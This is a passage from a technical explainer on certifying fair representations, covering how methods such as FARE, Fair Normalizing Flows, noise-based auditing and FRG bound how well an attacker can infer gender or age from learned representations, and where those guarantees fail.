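|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of women | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Larger of the two | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last row adds up to 1.1, so the best balanced accuracy is 0.55 and the total variation distance is 0.1. We can check this limit directly, because three cells allow only eight yes-or-no rules. Accepting only cell 1 admits 50% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 0.1. Three other rules have the same gap, and the remaining four have none. A rule that uses random choices is a mixture of these eight, so its gap can't exceed 0.1 either.

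This limit is an average, like balanced accuracy, so a distance of 0.1 could also mean that z reveals the gender of 10% of people with certainty.

### Why the encoder needs a restriction

A neural network can give every person a different z. A sample then contains one person at each point, which is not enough to estimate p₀ and p₁. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, prove that this can defeat any audit. Suppose the encoder has K equally likely outputs, and a separate coin toss decides for each output whether everyone there is a woman or a man. Gender is then a function of z, so the total variation distance is 1. But an auditor with n records knows nothing about outputs that are missing from them, and a new person has a missing output with probability

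$$\left(1-\frac1K\right)^{n}.$$

With the 45,222 Adult records, this is about 96% for a million outputs and 1% for ten thousand. Such cases are rare in real data, but a guarantee without assumptions about the data has to cover them. A guarantee against every adversary therefore requires the designer to restrict the encoder or assume something about the data.

### FARE

FARE, which Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FARE*, uses a decision tree as its encoder. The tree asks a series of questions about a person's record, such as whether their age is above a threshold, and each final branch is a cell. Everyone in a cell gets the same z, a typical record for that cell. To choose the questions, FARE minimizes

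$$(1-\gamma)\,2p_y(1-p_y)+\gamma\big(0.5-2p_s(1-p_s)\big),$$

averaged over the new branches, where p_y and p_s are the shares of high earners and of women in a branch. The first term favors branches whose members have similar incomes. The second favors an even mix of men and women, and γ sets the balance.

With k cells, the best attacker's balanced accuracy is

$$BA^{*}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(i)\,\max\left(\frac{P(\text{man}\mid i)}{2P(\text{man})},\;\frac{P(\text{woman}\mid i)}{2P(\text{woman})}\right).$$

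Every term is a proportion that the designer can estimate by counting. FARE replaces the estimates with cautious limits in three steps:

1. It bounds the overall shares of men and women from the training data, with a 0.5% chance of error.
2. It bounds the shares within each cell from validation data that played no part in growing the tree. The chance that any of these limits fails is at most 4%.
3. It bounds the average over cells from test data, with a 0.5% chance of error.

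The first two steps use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are valid for proportions at any sample size. The third uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from its expected value. If S is the resulting limit on BA*, the certificate is 2S − 1, and it holds with 95% confidence for every classifier and every attacker that uses only z.

In the three-cell example, suppose the groups are equally large, each step has 10,000 records, and the sample proportions equal the true ones. The certificate is then about 0.18, while the true distance is 0.10. With a million records per step, the certificate falls to about 0.11.

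Jovanović and colleagues varied the maximum number of cells under three settings. Each entry gives the accuracy of a neural network trained on z, its demographic-parity gap and the certificate:

| Maximum cells | Fairness first | Balanced | Accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5%, 0.001, 0.028 | 78.6%, 0.029, 0.067 | 78.6%, 0.081, 0.138 |
| 8 | 77.3%, 0.007, 0.041 | 80.0%, 0.057, 0.113 | 80.2%, 0.080, 0.163 |
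| 50 | 77.7%, 0.004, 0.082 | 80.5%, 0.049, 0.191 | 81.2%, 0.058, 0.303 |

In the last column, the network's own gap shrinks as the number of cells grows, while the certificate more than doubles. Part of that increase is statistical uncertainty, because each cell contains fewer people, but part may be real leakage that doesn't help predict income, the task the network was trained on.

They also tested whether the representations were useful for new tasks. Using health-insurance claims, with age as the sensitive attribute, they predicted five groups of medical conditions. The competitors were FCRL, FNF (a method with known densities, described below) and sIPM, which minimizes the largest difference between groups that a simple sigmoid function can detect. These are the best accuracies with a gap of at most 0.20, with a dash where a method never met the limit:

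| Condition group | FARE | FCRL | FNF | sIPM | FARE's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISCHRT | 79.3% | 78.6% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 0.73 |
| NEUMENT | 73.2% | 72.4% | 71.9% | 76.6% | 0.72 |
| ARTHSPIN | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.9% | 78.3% | 0.55 |
| METAB3 | 69.8% | 69.2% | 75.0% | – | 0.48 |
| MSC2A3 | 67.4% | 70.5% | 73.0% | – | 0.48 |

FARE was the only method that could also meet a limit of 0.05 on all five tasks. But the certificates in the table are weak. A value of 0.73 allows an attacker with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, even though the classifier for the medical task has a gap below 0.20.

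In another test on the same dataset, one representation had a certificate of 0.391, and the usual network trained on it had a gap of 0.262. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, including 12 trained to be as unfair as possible. Several had larger gaps than the usual network, but none exceeded the certificate.

The 95% confidence applies to a single encoder fixed in advance. If a designer computes certificates for 100 trees and publishes the lowest, any of the 100 could be too low by chance, so the confidence in the published value may be much lower than 95%. Certifying the chosen tree again on fresh data would fix this.

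### Encoders with known densities

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, keep a continuous representation but require the encoder to be invertible. Their method, FNF, uses one encoder for men and another for women. If the designer knows the probability density p_a of the original records in each group a, the density of z follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p_{Z_a}(z)=\log p_a\big(f_a^{-1}(z)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_a^{-1}}{\partial z}\right| .$$

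The last term accounts for stretching. For example, an encoder that doubles every distance along a line halves the density. The best attacker compares the two densities at z and guesses the group with the larger density, so it needs no training. The designer can estimate its score by averaging over records drawn from the known densities. About 87,000 draws per group are enough to estimate the total variation distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

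Using a separate encoder for each group can achieve what a single encoder can't. In one of the paper's examples, the first group's points cluster around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and the second group's around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The target is whether the two coordinates have the same sign. Multiplying the second group's points by −1 makes the groups' distributions identical and keeps the target perfectly predictable. Adversarial training rarely found a representation this good in runs with 100 random seeds. However, the designer must know each person's group to encode their record.

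For categorical data, Balunović and colleagues prove that the best invertible encoder lists each group's possible records in order of probability and matches them by rank. In the three-cell example, the sorted probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for men and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for women, so relabeling the cells can't bring the distance below its current 0.1. Matching by rank may also pair high earners with low earners. Balunović and colleagues therefore offer a variant that first sorts people by predicted income, which protects accuracy but somewhat reduces fairness.

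On the Adult data, a maximum-entropy adversary appeared to limit attackers of its own type to 50.0% accuracy, but other attackers reached 85.2%. For LAFTR, attackers' accuracy rose from 72.1% to 84.6%. Against FNF, the attacker reached 59.6%, just under the bound of 61.1%. FNF predicted income with 84.4% accuracy, compared with about 86% for the other two methods.

The main weakness is the assumption that the densities are known, since these experiments used estimates. If each estimate is within ε/2 of the truth in total variation, the true distance between the groups exceeds the calculated one by at most ε. But Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that ε is often impossible to compute. Jovanović and colleagues object that estimating a density with high confidence generally requires restrictive assumptions, such as a limit on how sharply it can change. The 61.1% bound is therefore guaranteed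 only for the estimated population, although tests on the real population support it.

### Certificates from added noise

Gitiaux and Rangwala instead add random Gaussian noise to the output of an ordinary neural encoder. Each person's representation becomes a cloud of possible values, so an attacker can no longer exploit tiny differences between people. The clouds around the n₀ men and n₁ women in the sample also provide an estimate of each group's density. An auditor that guesses the group with the higher estimated density falls short of the best attacker's gap by an expected amount of at most

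$$2\exp\left(\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\left(\frac1{\sqrt{n_0}}+\frac1{\sqrt{n_1}}\right),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and R is the greatest length of any representation before the noise.

The encoder's outputs must therefore have a known maximum length, and the noise must be large relative to it. With 22,611 people in each group, the limit is 0.04 if R = σ, but 2.4 if R = 3σ, which is useless because no gap exceeds 1. In one of their experiments on Adult, σ was 0.015. The limit is then below 1 only if every representation lies within about 0.04 of the origin before noise is added.

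The limit also applies to the average over possible samples, not to the designer's particular sample. By Markov's inequality, an expected shortfall of 0.04 guarantees with 95% confidence only that the actual shortfall is below about 0.9.

The tests were more encouraging. On artificial data arranged in two spirals, an auditor trained alongside the encoder measured a gap of 0.05 without noise, but a later attacker achieved 0.79. With added noise, the figures were 0.08 and 0.13. On images of simple shapes, they were 0.02 and 0.54 without noise and 0.14 and 0.20 with it. Noise made the audit much more accurate, though the later attacker still achieved a larger gap than the auditor measured on both datasets. Noise also removed most of the detail from the representation of the spirals, raising the reconstruction error from 0.09 to 1.19. As with the noisy X-ray encoder, the protection assumes that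 an attacker sees only one noisy copy of each record.

### High-confidence guarantees with a trained adversary

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, the most recent of these certification methods. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap ε and the acceptable chance δ of exceeding it. FRG trains an encoder on one part of the data, using an adversary that takes one to ten gradient steps after each encoder update. It then trains the adversary further on that encoder's output and measures the gap on held-out data. FRG releases the encoder if the upper confidence limit from a t-test is at most ε, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". It doesn't try a second encoder on the same test data, because repeated attempts would undermine the stated confidence.

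The guarantee for every attacker assumes that the final test uses an optimal adversary, but Luo and colleagues approximate it with a trained network. The test therefore controls estimation error but not optimisation or approximation error. If men are at 0 and women are at −1 or +1, the representation would pass a test that uses a linear adversary at any confidence level the user chose, even though the two groups don't overlap.

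In tests on census and insurance data with δ = 0.1, FRG returned a solution in at least 90% of runs and met the chosen limit at least 90% of the time. Several competitors, including LAFTR and FCRL, met the limit on validation data but often failed on test data, so controlling estimation error is worthwhile. But each setting had only 20 runs, and even a perfect record in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of 14%.

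FARE also met the limits reliably, but Luo and colleagues criticize its certificates as loose, often several times larger than the requested ε. Part of this difference arises because FARE's certificate is a stronger guarantee, which covers attackers that nobody has trained.

### What a certificate adds to a solved adversary

A solved kernel adversary does provide a limit, but only for attackers of restricted complexity. Let f be a function that a kernel method can produce, with norm ‖f‖, a measure of how large and sharply varying it is. Then

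$$\Big|\mathbb E[f(z)\mid\text{women}]-\mathbb E[f(z)\mid\text{men}]\Big|\le\lVert f\rVert\cdot\mathrm{MMD}.$$

With men at 0, women at −1 or +1 and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is about 0.6. A function that is 0 for every man and 1 for every woman must therefore have a norm of at least 1.7. If the encoder divides z by ten, the MMD falls to 0.0086 and the required norm rises to at least 116. The total variation distance is 1 in both cases, and a later attacker can use functions with large norms.

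*FairSplit* (2026) uses a bound of this type for a linear classifier on embeddings from pretrained image models. The bound combines the classifier's largest weight with a linear version of HSIC to limit how far apart the groups' average scores can be. It was 2.0 times the actual difference on Adult and 14.3 times on criminal records. The bound applies to the classifier whose weights were used to calculate it, so an attacker with larger weights or a nonlinear model can exceed it.

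A solved adversary restricts the designer much less, allowing almost any differentiable encoder. In the main experiments, FARE's most accurate trees were at most 1.5 percentage points below an unprotected classifier, but on three of the five new medical tasks FARE scored 4 to 6 points below the best competitor. On a crime dataset, FNF reduced the total variation distance from 1.00 to 0.23, while accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. Much of that loss may be unavoidable, since the target and the sensitive attribute are strongly related in that dataset.

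The two approaches can be combined. FARE's statistical procedure works for any encoder with a finite number of outputs, so a designer could train a network against a kernel adversary, round its outputs to a few values and certify the result on new data. Jovanović and colleagues got much worse results using ordinary k-means clustering as the encoder than using their tree, but that clustering ignored the sensitive attribute.

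### Changes in the population

All these certificates apply to the population that the data came from. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no fixed representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population, unless it permits only constant decisions. With the three-cell encoder, for example, if all the men who apply to some bank branch are in cell 1 and all the women are in cell 3, accepting only cell 1 produces a gap of 1.

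They also discuss a bank branch where the ratio of the groups differs from that in the training data. That change alone would not invalidate a certificate based on total variation, which compares the distribution of z within one group to its distribution within the other. A change in which men or which women apply could invalidate it. If each group's distribution moves by at most η in total variation, the distance between the groups grows by at most 2η. A certificate of 0.10 would become 0.20 for η = 0.05, but the designer needs a reason to believe η is that small. When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian census data from 2015 and tested it on data from 2016, the results were somewhat worse.

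Newer work certifies fairness under such shifts, but only for individual predictors, so a different classifier trained on the same representation would need a new certificate. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives guarantees that hold across a range of group compositions. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) covers all populations within a chosen Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data would have to move to turn one population into another.

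### Attackers with side information

The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who knows something besides z. In the earlier example with two coin flips, the total variation distance is 0 for z alone but 1 for z together with the target. To cover such an attacker, the designer has to certify the pair.

This would be of little use for the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs are so strongly associated that the diagnosis alone gives a distance of 0.77. The designer could instead certify z separately for each diagnosis. FARE can do this because the equalized-odds fairness criterion requires the same calculation. However, Lechner and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, no representation can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks and still allow accurate predictions of both.

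Small groups are another obstacle. Only 170 of the roughly 16,000 X-rays without a collapsed lung show a tube. Even if FARE could use all of these images in each of its first two steps, its certificate for this group would be above 0.4 for an encoder that puts every image in a single cell and so reveals nothing.

Comparing the attacker's AUC with that of the diagnosis alone doesn't bound the leakage either. If z revealed nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis, no attacker could exceed the diagnosis's AUC, so a higher score would prove extra leakage. But extra leakage is still possible when the attacker scores lower. After LEACE, the attacker who saw only z scored below the diagnosis, even though tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

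### Embeddings of large models

No certificate from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover every attacker on the embeddings of a large model. Luo and colleagues mention BERT and GPT-4 as reasons for certifying representations, but they tested FRG on tabular data. Simai and colleagues work with the embeddings of several language models, but their main theorem assumes the independence that a certificate would have to establish. Their theorem for imperfect reconstruction limits how much useful information is lost, not how much an attacker can recover.

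FARE's procedure would be valid for an embedding rounded to a finite number of values, but it would need a very large amount of data. Even an eight-bit code has 256 cells. With 10,000 validation records, each cell would contain about 39 records, and the certificate would exceed 0.5 even if the code revealed nothing. With a million records in each step, the certificate could fall below 0.1, but eight bits can hold only a small part of what a 768-dimensional embedding contains.

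The limit for added noise doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it requires noise in each coordinate comparable to the length of the whole embedding. If R = 2σ, the noise added to a 768-dimensional embedding would typically be about 14 times as long as the embedding.
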